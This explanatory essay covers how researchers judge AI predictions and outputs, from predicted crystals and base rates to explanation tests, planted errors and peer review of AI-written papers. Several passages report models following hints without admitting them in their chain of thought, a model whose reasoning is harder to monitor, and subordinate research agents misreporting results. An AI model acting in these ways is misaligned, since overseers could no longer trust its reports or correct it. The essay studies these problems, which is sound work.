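Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses". Treating them as hypotheses is the better default, because it leads a researcher to check the details that her conclusion depends on. The predictions can still be good evidence. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test on 215 crystal structures that had originally needed extra experiments to solve. Researchers used AlphaFold's predictions as starting models for interpreting the X-ray data, and this worked for 208 of them. If the microbiologist only needs to know the overall fold of a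 well-studied kind of protein, she can reasonably rely on a high-confidence prediction. She should treat the narrower pocket as a hypothesis until someone has measured it.

Boge points out in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that AlphaFold 2 predicts how a protein folds without explaining why it folds that way. That question remains open even when the predicted structure is correct.

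### Predicted crystals and the base rate

Materials scientists face a harder version of this problem. The microbiologist wants to know the shape of a protein that exists, whereas materials scientists must find out whether anyone can make a predicted crystal that may never have existed.

Google DeepMind used AI to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed 380,000 of them as stable. According to the Chinese newspaper article *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (光明日报, 2026), experiments have confirmed fewer than 0.2 per cent, which is fewer than 760 crystals if the percentage refers to those classed as stable. Li Guojie, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argues that AI has produced a mass of plausible hypotheses, most of which nobody can verify, and that researchers waste resources on low-priority candidates.

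The small percentage does not show that the predictions are wrong, because the crystals that have not been made include some that nobody has tried to make. To judge the model, a critic would need to know how many attempts succeeded and how the laboratories chose what to attempt. The results can also be ambiguous, since a failure may be due to a bad recipe, and an apparent success may be a known compound whose X-ray pattern closely resembles that of the predicted one.

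Li's concern about wasted effort is more serious when stable crystals are rare among the candidates. Suppose a model screens 10,000 candidates, of which 1 per cent are stable. Its sensitivity, or recall, is 90 per cent, so it identifies 90 of the 100 stable crystals. Its specificity is 95 per cent, so it rejects 9,405 of the 9,900 unstable ones and wrongly accepts the other 495.

| | Model says stable | Model says unstable | Total |
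|---|---|---|---|
| Truly stable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly unstable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 crystals that the model calls stable really are, or about 15 per cent. The false positives outnumber the true ones because 5 per cent of a very large group is more than 90 per cent of a small one. For any base rate, which is the share of candidates that are truly stable, the calculation is:

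share of positives that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A published test score can hide this. If the developers test the same model on 100 stable and 100 unstable crystals, it will call 95 of them stable, and 90 of those will be stable, a success rate of 95 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the mix of crystals the model receives.

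The model could still be very useful, although it would be a mistake to announce its 585 predictions as discoveries. A laboratory that picked candidates at random would have to test about 100 to find one stable crystal, but it would need to test only six or seven from the model's list.

### Shortcuts and explanations

The calculation assumes that the model's error rates will be the same for new candidates. They may differ if the model has learned a shortcut, like the ruler in the tumour images. Training rewards any pattern that reduces errors, and a ruler is much easier to detect than a subtle sign of cancer.

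Interpretability methods are meant to show what a model relied on. A common one, the saliency map, shades the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and could show that the model relied on the ruler.

Other shortcuts would be harder to spot. Suppose Hospital A's scanner also gave every image slightly higher contrast, and the network relied on that instead of the ruler. The saliency map might then highlight the tumour, where the contrast is strongest. A pathologist would probably find this reassuring, although the network was still only recognizing the hospital.

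Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, writes that explanation methods can indicate which data were important to a model's prediction, but usually not how the model used them. The maps of important data can also be inaccurate, and the same result may have more than one map. Mengaldo hopes that scientists will make discoveries by studying where the important data differ from what they expected, but warns that the patterns may be spurious.

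Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the input. Boge describes a particle physics experiment in which a network learned to tell known particles from new ones. Physicists normally do this by calculating quantities such as the masses of short-lived particles. When the researchers statistically removed this information from the data, the network failed, which suggests it had been using the same quantities.

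The tumour group could do something similar by pasting the ruler into images from Hospital B. If the labels changed from benign to malignant, the ruler would be the likely cause. The group should also paste in a meaningless mark of the same size, to check whether any unfamiliar object would change the labels. This test can confirm a suspected shortcut, but the group still needs images from a third hospital to rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

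### Four checks before relying on a prediction

The first check is to test the model on kinds of cases that were absent from its training data. A random split usually makes the test too easy, because the test set will contain close relatives of the training examples. Someone screening crystals could instead withhold every compound containing a certain element from training, and a biologist could withhold a whole family of proteins. If accuracy is 95 per cent on a random split but 70 per cent on the withheld group, the lower figure is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar candidates.

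Next, the researcher should check that the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the crystal model gives 100 candidates an 80 per cent chance of being stable, but only 50 prove stable when tested. The model is overconfident, and the researcher should treat its "80 per cent" as about 50 per cent. She should repeat this check for each kind of case that matters to her, since AlphaFold's scores are informative for many proteins but too high for some disordered regions.

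The model should also beat a simple alternative, on a measure that suits the purpose. Accuracy is a poor measure for the crystals, because a rule that labels every crystal unstable would be right 99 per cent of the time. The microbiologist's simple alternative is to assume that a mutation leaves the pocket unchanged. She could test AlphaFold against this assumption on 20 mutated proteins whose measured structures were not in its training data. If AlphaFold's predictions of pocket width are off by 0.5 Å on average and the "no change" assumption is off by 0.4 Å, the predictions are not useful to her for judging the effect of mutations.

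Finally, she or her colleagues should test a random sample of the predictions by experiment. A laboratory might choose 40 at random from the 585 crystals that the model predicts are stable, and manage to make six. The success rate would be 15 per cent, and the rate for the whole list would probably be between 7 and 29 per cent. If the laboratory had instead chosen the 40 that looked easiest to make, it would have learned little about the other 545.

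The laboratory should also try to make some crystals that it already knows are stable. If its methods work for only seven out of ten of these, some of the 34 failures in the sample were probably stable. Dividing 15 per cent by 0.7 gives a corrected estimate of about 21 per cent, provided the new crystals are no harder to make than the known ones.

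## Testing whether an AI system is scrutable

The checks described so far deal with one result at a time. A laboratory choosing an AI system, or a journal deciding which files authors must submit, needs to know how often people find the system's mistakes across many results, and how much work that takes.

Researchers can measure whether an AI system is scrutable in four ways. They can ask readers to predict the system's next answer, or check whether its stated reasoning mentions the inputs that changed its answer. They can also plant errors and count how many a reader finds, or time how long a reader takes to check each claim. The results apply only to readers like those who took the test, since a statistician may catch errors that a student would miss.

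### Predicting the system's next answer

A reader who understands why a system gave one answer should be able to predict what it will do with a slightly different input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes an early version of this test, in which people predict a model's behaviour on edited data. Suppose the microbiologist's assistant deletes the blank readings and explains that it removes rows where the instrument failed. She predicts that it will keep a row marked "culture died". If the assistant deletes that row too, its explanation has misled her.

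One case proves little, so she tries 40 altered files. For each file, she makes one prediction from the assistant's earlier answer alone and another after reading its explanation. Suppose she is right 24 times without the explanation (60 per cent) and 32 times with it (80 per cent). Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible and call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

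NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Her score is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, so the explanation removed half of her errors. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made her predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed only in age. The models' explanations raised the accuracy of predictions of their answers by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for NSG scores of 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer.

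Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors reached the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The predictors in this study were themselves language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that a model can bypass the explanation, so its score may not show what a person would learn. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as models. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, a "robot's" answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how the robot would answer the follow-up. Explanations made both people and models more accurate, but the gain depended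 on how the researchers had altered the original question to create the follow-up. The gain averaged about 30 percentage points for the weaker of the two models and 15 for the stronger, which predicted fairly well without explanations.

The kind of explanation matters too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared lists of influential features with a model's written reasoning. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the written reasoning was substantially more useful for prediction.

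All of these experiments used short questions with a fixed set of answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended requests, and found that explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not help five model predictors. An odd decision midway through a data analysis is more like these cases than like a yes-or-no question about a heart patient, so the positive results may not carry over to situations where a scientist most needs an explanation.

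Predicting a system's outputs accurately does not show that they are correct, either. Someone who knows that the tumour network calls every image with a ruler malignant can predict all its labels, including the wrong ones. A reader who never tries covering the ruler could also predict the labels well without learning what the network responds to.

### Whether the stated reasoning mentions what changed the answer

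Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. To test its faithfulness, researchers usually ask a question, then ask it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B was not the model's first answer. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The score is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

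Young (2026) gave this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models in *Lie to Me*. The 498 multiple-choice questions included graduate-level science, and the six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, information in the question's metadata and supposedly leaked answers. Across 41,832 runs, scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

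The scores also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second did the same search, then sent the cases without a match to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning it.

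| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first when scored by the panel and seventh when scored by the stricter judge. A laboratory choosing between two models should therefore compare only scores produced by the same method.

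It also matters whether the reader receives the model's reasoning or only its final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The reasoning probably acknowledged the hint less often than these figures suggest, because the keywords included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which may appear by chance in a long chain of thought. Even so, an editor who asks for a log should ask for the reasoning as well as the answers.

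*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint makes a model look more closely at option B, and the model then finds a good argument for B and answers B. The written argument may have produced the answer, yet the model fails the test. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence. The test is therefore better evidence about whether a reader would learn of a particular influence than about everything that happened inside the model.

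The test also covers only the influences that someone thought to plant. A model that always acknowledges a professor's opinion may still fail to mention that it copied a routine from a textbook, as the microbiologist's assistant may have done when it deleted the blanks.

Newer models may not be easier to check by reading their chain of thought. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. It also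 concluded that auditors need methods other than reading the chain of thought.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that can repeat internal computation without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all. Even the reasoning text that people can read now can fail as a check on a model.

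### Finding planted errors

The most direct way to test whether readers can find serious errors is to plant some. Researchers take reports that experts have checked, put one serious error into half of them, and mix the two halves together. Some readers get only the finished report, while others also get the code and logs. Each reader decides whether a report is flawed and, if so, must point to the error, so that lucky guesses don't count. The researchers then count the flawed reports readers catch and the sound ones they flag by mistake.

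More access can help a lot, as it did for Luo's AI auditor. Researchers also use planted errors to grade AI reviewers, but the journal's purpose here is to learn what a person can find.

An explanation from the system itself is the easiest thing to add to an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. In their study, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants rejected Theta's answer, and how confident they were in their own final answer when Theta was wrong.

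| What participants saw | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 5.43 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 5.61 |

Participants agreed with Theta more often when its answer came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong, and they were more confident. Sources did more to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Without sources, participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With sources, they rejected wrong answers more often. They opened a source in only about a quarter of the tasks that provided any.

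Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half.

These were trivia questions, and most participants had little knowledge to check an explanation against. A specialist might read one more critically. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports mixed results from other experiments. Some kinds of explanation helped people use AI advice more efficiently, others made them rely on it too much, and information about the model's uncertainty tended to reduce this overreliance. A developer who claims that explanations make a system easier to scrutinize should report how often readers rejected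 its wrong answers, because readers' confidence can rise even when their judgement does not improve.

### A worked example

Suppose a journal runs a planted-error test with 50 flawed and 50 sound reports. Readers who have only the paper flag 30 of the flawed reports (60 per cent). A second group, which also has the logs, flags 40 (80 per cent). Each group wrongly flags 10 of the sound reports (20 per cent).

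Judging how well readers spot flawed reports requires counting both the flawed reports they miss and the sound ones they flag, because a reader who flagged every report would catch all the flawed ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which models a fallible person questioning an AI system, keeps the two kinds of mistake separate for this reason. Psychologists combine the two error rates into d-prime (d′), a measure of how well someone tells two groups apart.

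The idea is that every report strikes the reader as more or less suspicious, and that flawed reports seem more suspicious on average. The reader flags any report above some threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of flawed reports flagged) − z(share of sound reports flagged)

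The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 60 per cent gives 0.25, 80 per cent gives 0.84 and 20 per cent gives −0.84.

- With the paper alone, d′ = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1.
- With the logs, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.7.

A score of zero would mean that readers could not tell flawed reports from sound ones, so the logs helped considerably. If the readers with only the paper had instead become more suspicious and flagged 80 per cent of the flawed reports and 40 per cent of the sound ones, they would have caught as many flawed reports as the group with logs. But their d′ would still be 1.1, because they would have lowered their threshold for flagging a report without getting better at telling the two kinds apart.

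The test is also small. With 50 flawed reports per group, the difference of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points. The journal could be fairly confident that the logs helped, but not about how much.

Half the reports in the test were flawed, but the proportion among real submissions is probably lower. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 submissions if 10 per cent were flawed.

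| | Paper alone | Paper and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports flagged, out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Sound reports flagged, out of 900 | 180 | 180 |
| Share of flagged reports that are flawed | 25% | 31% |
| Share of unflagged reports that are flawed | 5.3% | 2.7% |

Even with logs, only 80 of the 260 flagged reports, or about 31 per cent, are flawed. As with the predicted crystals, most of the positives come from the larger group, which here is the sound reports. But the logs halve the share of flawed reports among those that readers let through, which may matter more to the journal.

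The journal could also ask readers to flag a report only when they are more certain. If d′ stayed at 1.7 and readers flagged just 5 per cent of the sound reports, they would catch about 52 of the 100 flawed ones and wrongly flag 45 sound ones. Slightly more than half of the flags would be right, but nearly half of the flawed reports would go unflagged. The better threshold depends on whether a flag leads to a question for the authors or to a rejection.

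### Timing the checks

The readers in this example may have spent an hour or a week on each report. To measure this time, researchers can split a report into separate claims, time each reader from opening the files to reaching a verdict, and record whether the verdict is right. The most useful score is minutes per correct verdict, because a reader can reach a wrong verdict quickly.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used checking tools to examine claims in data-based articles. They reached an average of six verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. Scientific claims are likely to take longer, especially when the reader has to run code.

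*FactReview* (2026) timed people reviewing research papers. Each of its three conditions had 36 reviews.

| Help available to the reviewer | Problems found per paper | Minutes per review | Minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently none | 5.6 | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| A report from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 7.1 | 33.7 | 4.7 |
| A report from FactReview, which checks claims against evidence | 9.4 | 24.8 | 2.6 |

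The gain is large, but the comparison favors the tools. The researchers generated the reports in advance, so the measured time excluded the software's running time. Reading a list of problems is also much quicker than finding them, and a hurried reviewer may accept an item without checking it properly. A stronger test would add false problems to some reports and measure how often reviewers accept them.

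Checking a text often costs more than writing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) found that the cheapest models could write a piece of misinformation for about 0.1 cents, while an AI agent spent more than 20 cents checking it. On average, web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. Research papers differ from these news-style articles, but a scientist who has to look up sources faces a similar imbalance.

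The average time a check takes can hide a lot of variation. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that the time depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, how expert the reader is and how serious a mistake would be. Readers cannot work it out from the length of the text. They can check a page of routine arithmetic in minutes, but a one-line claim that a mutation protects bacteria may take months to test.

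A test that times the checking of single claims also gives little information about the report as a whole. Bańka (2026) shows in *More Claims, Less Evidence* that when readers can check only a fixed number of claims, a pass means less as the report gets longer. Suppose 10 per cent of reports contain one false claim, and a reader has time to check ten claims chosen at random. In a report with 20 claims, she has a 50 per cent chance of checking the false one, and a report that passes has about a 5 per cent chance of containing it. In a report with 200 claims, her chance of checking it falls to 5 per cent, and a report that passes has about a 9.5 per cent chance of containing it, barely below the initial 10 per cent.

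### Training a model to be easier to check

If checking takes too long, developers can try to train a model to write more legible solutions, ones that a weaker checker can follow. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. A stronger model (the prover) wrote solutions, and a weaker model (the verifier) estimated whether each was correct. The prover sometimes had to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The researchers trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, trained the prover against the improved verifier, and repeated the process.

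Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution the prover writes and rejects any incorrect one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

But the prover became less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner's team called this loss the legibility tax. The loss is awkward for a laboratory, because the more legible model also makes more errors for its readers to find.

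Kim and Lee avoided the loss by dividing the work between two models. They first trained one model, the solver, solely to get the right answer. They then trained the other, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a weaker verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right and the translator 56.9 per cent. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3 per cent. The translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

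They call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, so a faithful translation need not show how the solver reached that answer. This hardly matters for a proof, but a translated data analysis could leave out runs that the solver discarded.

Another approach is to set the checking procedure in advance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method by Amit and colleagues in which developers write the procedure by hand and train a model to satisfy it. The procedure must reject wrong answers however persuasive the model becomes. The method works only where someone can write such a procedure, so it suits calculations better than a paper's discussion section.

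### Scoring agents against scientific expectations

Whether readers can check an agent is a separate question from whether it does good science, but readers who know where it tends to fail can look there first. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 203 tasks based on public life-science data. The tasks have three levels.

| Level | Tasks | What the agent must do | What earns credit | Perfect scores |
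|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | 79 | Decide whether a dataset is fit to use | Noticing a defect, diagnosing it and dealing with it, or accepting sound data | 60.8% |
| 2. Analysis | 102 | Carry out an analysis that may contain a trap | Correct results, noticing the problem, a suitable method and a conclusion that reflects the limits | 34.2% |
| 3. Hypothesis | 22 | Propose and defend an explanation of the evidence | Support from the evidence, sound reasoning and novelty | 0.6% |

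In one second-level task, the agent must find regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The mark covers broad regions, but the software's default setting looks for narrow ones. With that setting, the program runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete, but it splits the regions into pieces and underestimates their total size. If the agent accepts the default, a reader would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

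At the third level, three other language models criticize the agent's hypothesis over three rounds. Another model then grades the hypothesis against a rubric, and the researchers review the grade. Some of the evidence contradicts the agent's stated expectations from before it saw the data, so the agent cannot do well by repeating textbook knowledge. An agent that gives a good reason for not proposing a hypothesis gets partial credit.

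GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 78.1 out of 100, but it did badly on sound data. Each model received eight sound datasets. Astra correctly accepted only one, Claude Opus 5 accepted five, and all eight models together accepted 19 of 64. Eight datasets are too few to rank the models reliably, but the overall result is reason for caution about using an agent as an auditor, because its alarms carry little information if it also flags most sound datasets.

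The agents also sometimes failed to act fully on problems they had noticed. In 126 of the 425 evaluations (29.6 per cent) where an agent got full credit for recognizing a problem in an analysis, it got only half credit for how well the conclusion reflected that problem. This is another reason for reviewers to see the full record, because someone who read only the conclusion would be more confident than the agent's own work justified.

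DISCERN mostly measures what Ratti calls tracking, meaning whether a tool meets the field's standards. It does not measure whether a biologist could have found the agent's mistakes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that short, separate tasks don't show how an agent would perform in a whole study, and that some of the public datasets may have been in the models' training data.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

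Planted errors can be easier to find than those agents make. If a researcher changes 0.72 to 0.92 in one table of the microbiologist's manuscript, the text and figures will still show 0.72, and a careful reader can spot the mismatch without knowing any biology. But when her assistant deletes the blanks, the table, text and figures all agree, because they all come from the same faulty code.

A better method is to put the error into the code, rerun the analysis and have the agent write the report again. Researchers can also use real errors, such as the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics papers, if readers have not heard about them. But these are errors that somebody has already found. Any collection of them will lack the ones that are hardest to notice, so the test will probably still overestimate how many errors readers catch in ordinary work.

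### Training to the test

Once buyers compare scores, developers have a reason to train models to score well. A developer could teach a model to mention a professor's opinion in its reasoning whenever the prompt includes one. That would raise the model's score on the best-known hint, even if its reasoning still omitted other influences.

*Would this change your answer?* shows how such training can go wrong. After the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour, the new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models gave confident, specific explanations of what would have changed their answers, but these explanations were often wrong. A laboratory that tested the models only with weak predictors would have concluded that the training had worked.

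Outside testers can reduce the problem by writing new hints and errors for each round and keeping them secret until the round ends. They should also run several of the tests together, because a model that has learned to write persuasive explanations may score well on readers' confidence, but readers will miss the errors planted in its work.

### Errors beyond the reader's grasp

Readers cannot find errors they do not understand, and the same is sometimes true of software. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four language models judge sources. The models responded almost identically to valid and impossible statistics, even when they reasoned at length first. If a laboratory used such a model as its test reader, reports with impossible statistics would pass, and the system that wrote them would look better than it was.

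A low score from a weak reader shows that this reader cannot check the system's work, but it is a mistake to treat a report as sound because such a reader found nothing wrong with it. A journal can guard against this by testing readers on expert-confirmed errors of increasing difficulty. If readers find 80 per cent of the simple statistical errors, 50 per cent of the specialist ones and 20 per cent of the hardest, the journal should not rely on them for work that is harder still.

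This method stops working where experts cannot confirm the errors themselves. If no one can tell which arguments of a new kind are flawed, researchers cannot count the flaws that readers missed. They can test the parts that experts understand, or wait for an experiment or a formal proof to settle the question. Until then, they have no measured error rate for that kind of claim.

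## Reviewing AI-assisted papers

Specialists who review an AI-assisted paper can judge whether the argument makes sense and the methods suit the question, but they rarely rerun anything. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments and does not expect them to verify every line. Editors therefore need to know how much a favourable review establishes, and whether an AI reviewer could do the checks that specialists leave out.

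### How often two committees agree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, about a tenth of its submissions, to measure how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. The correlation between their average scores was 0.55, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly. In 2021 the committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of 882 papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023).

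The two committees would often agree by luck, because both reject most papers. If each accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers at random, they would disagree on about 35 per cent of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

Suppose the two committees each accept 227 of the same 1,000 papers and disagree on 230. Each has then accepted 115 papers that the other rejected, and both have accepted only 112. The other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that each accepted. Rejections were more consistent. The other committee would have agreed with about 85 per cent of them, although it would have agreed with 77 per cent by deciding at random.

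Acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good, and weaker evidence that it is correct. Two review committees could agree on every paper and still miss an error in code that no reviewer opened.

### What the acceptance of an AI-written paper shows

Developers sometimes cite peer review as evidence that their AI systems can do research. The AI Scientist v2 wrote three manuscripts for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

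These results show that an AI system can write a paper that reviewers consider good enough for the venue, but not how often it can do so, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted. If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰). The workshop result is more informative than most because the developers disclosed how many manuscripts they submitted, but three is a very small sample. An editor who reads that a system has "passed peer review" should ask how many of its papers were rejected.

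### Too many papers for the reviewers

ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018. Liu and colleagues cite 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for 2026, or about four reviews per paper. If each review took three hours, the reviews would take about 228,000 hours in total, which is more than a hundred people working full time could complete in a year. ICML 2026 had 23,918 submissions, according to the company blog post *ICML 2026 Review* (Xu, 2026).

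Large conferences use software to match papers with reviewers, and many papers go to reviewers who are inexperienced or work in a different field. Some reviewers pass the job on. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that AI probably wrote 21 per cent of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025.

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this pressure could become self-reinforcing. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick judgements based on outward signs of quality. If x is the share of authors who write for acceptance, a reviewer's gain from choosing the quick method is:

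γ + κx

Here γ is the gain from quick reviewing when no authors write for acceptance, and κ measures how much that gain rises as the share of such authors, x, grows. With γ = −2 and κ = 5, for example, quick reviewing becomes worthwhile once x exceeds 0.4. Authors have a similar threshold for writing for acceptance, which depends on how many reviewers use the quick method.

Careful reviewing and exploratory research sustain each other when both shares are below their thresholds, and quick reviewing and work written for acceptance sustain each other when both are above. A reform that reduced x from 0.9 to 0.6 would fail if most reviewers were still quick, because both groups would return to their old habits. The model's numbers are illustrative, so we cannot tell from it whether any conference has reached this point. But it gives a reason to reward careful reviewing directly instead of just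 processing submissions faster.

### Asking the people who know the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a more demanding kind of review, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade its output. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

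The team used two NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credits for the model and separate credits for experiments on graphics processors. It also had a computer, open web access and several AI reviewing tools. The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable draft.

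| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both graders thought the opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five reasons why the papers were still poor:

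- **Poor judgement of what is publishable.** The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings.
- **Little creativity when a design failed.** AI reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, and the agents responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims.
- **Failure to abandon a dead end.** The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, and never returned to the question with a new approach.
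- **Poor use of time and money.** The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The two runs spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their credits, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.
- **Drift from instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. However, a paper can report its experiments honestly and still draw a conclusion they do not support. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the TabPFN agent had concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

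To check whether the model or its software was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, its coding agent. This agent did better at finding a real dataset of the right kind. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution properly. The team again saw weak experiments and no new contribution.

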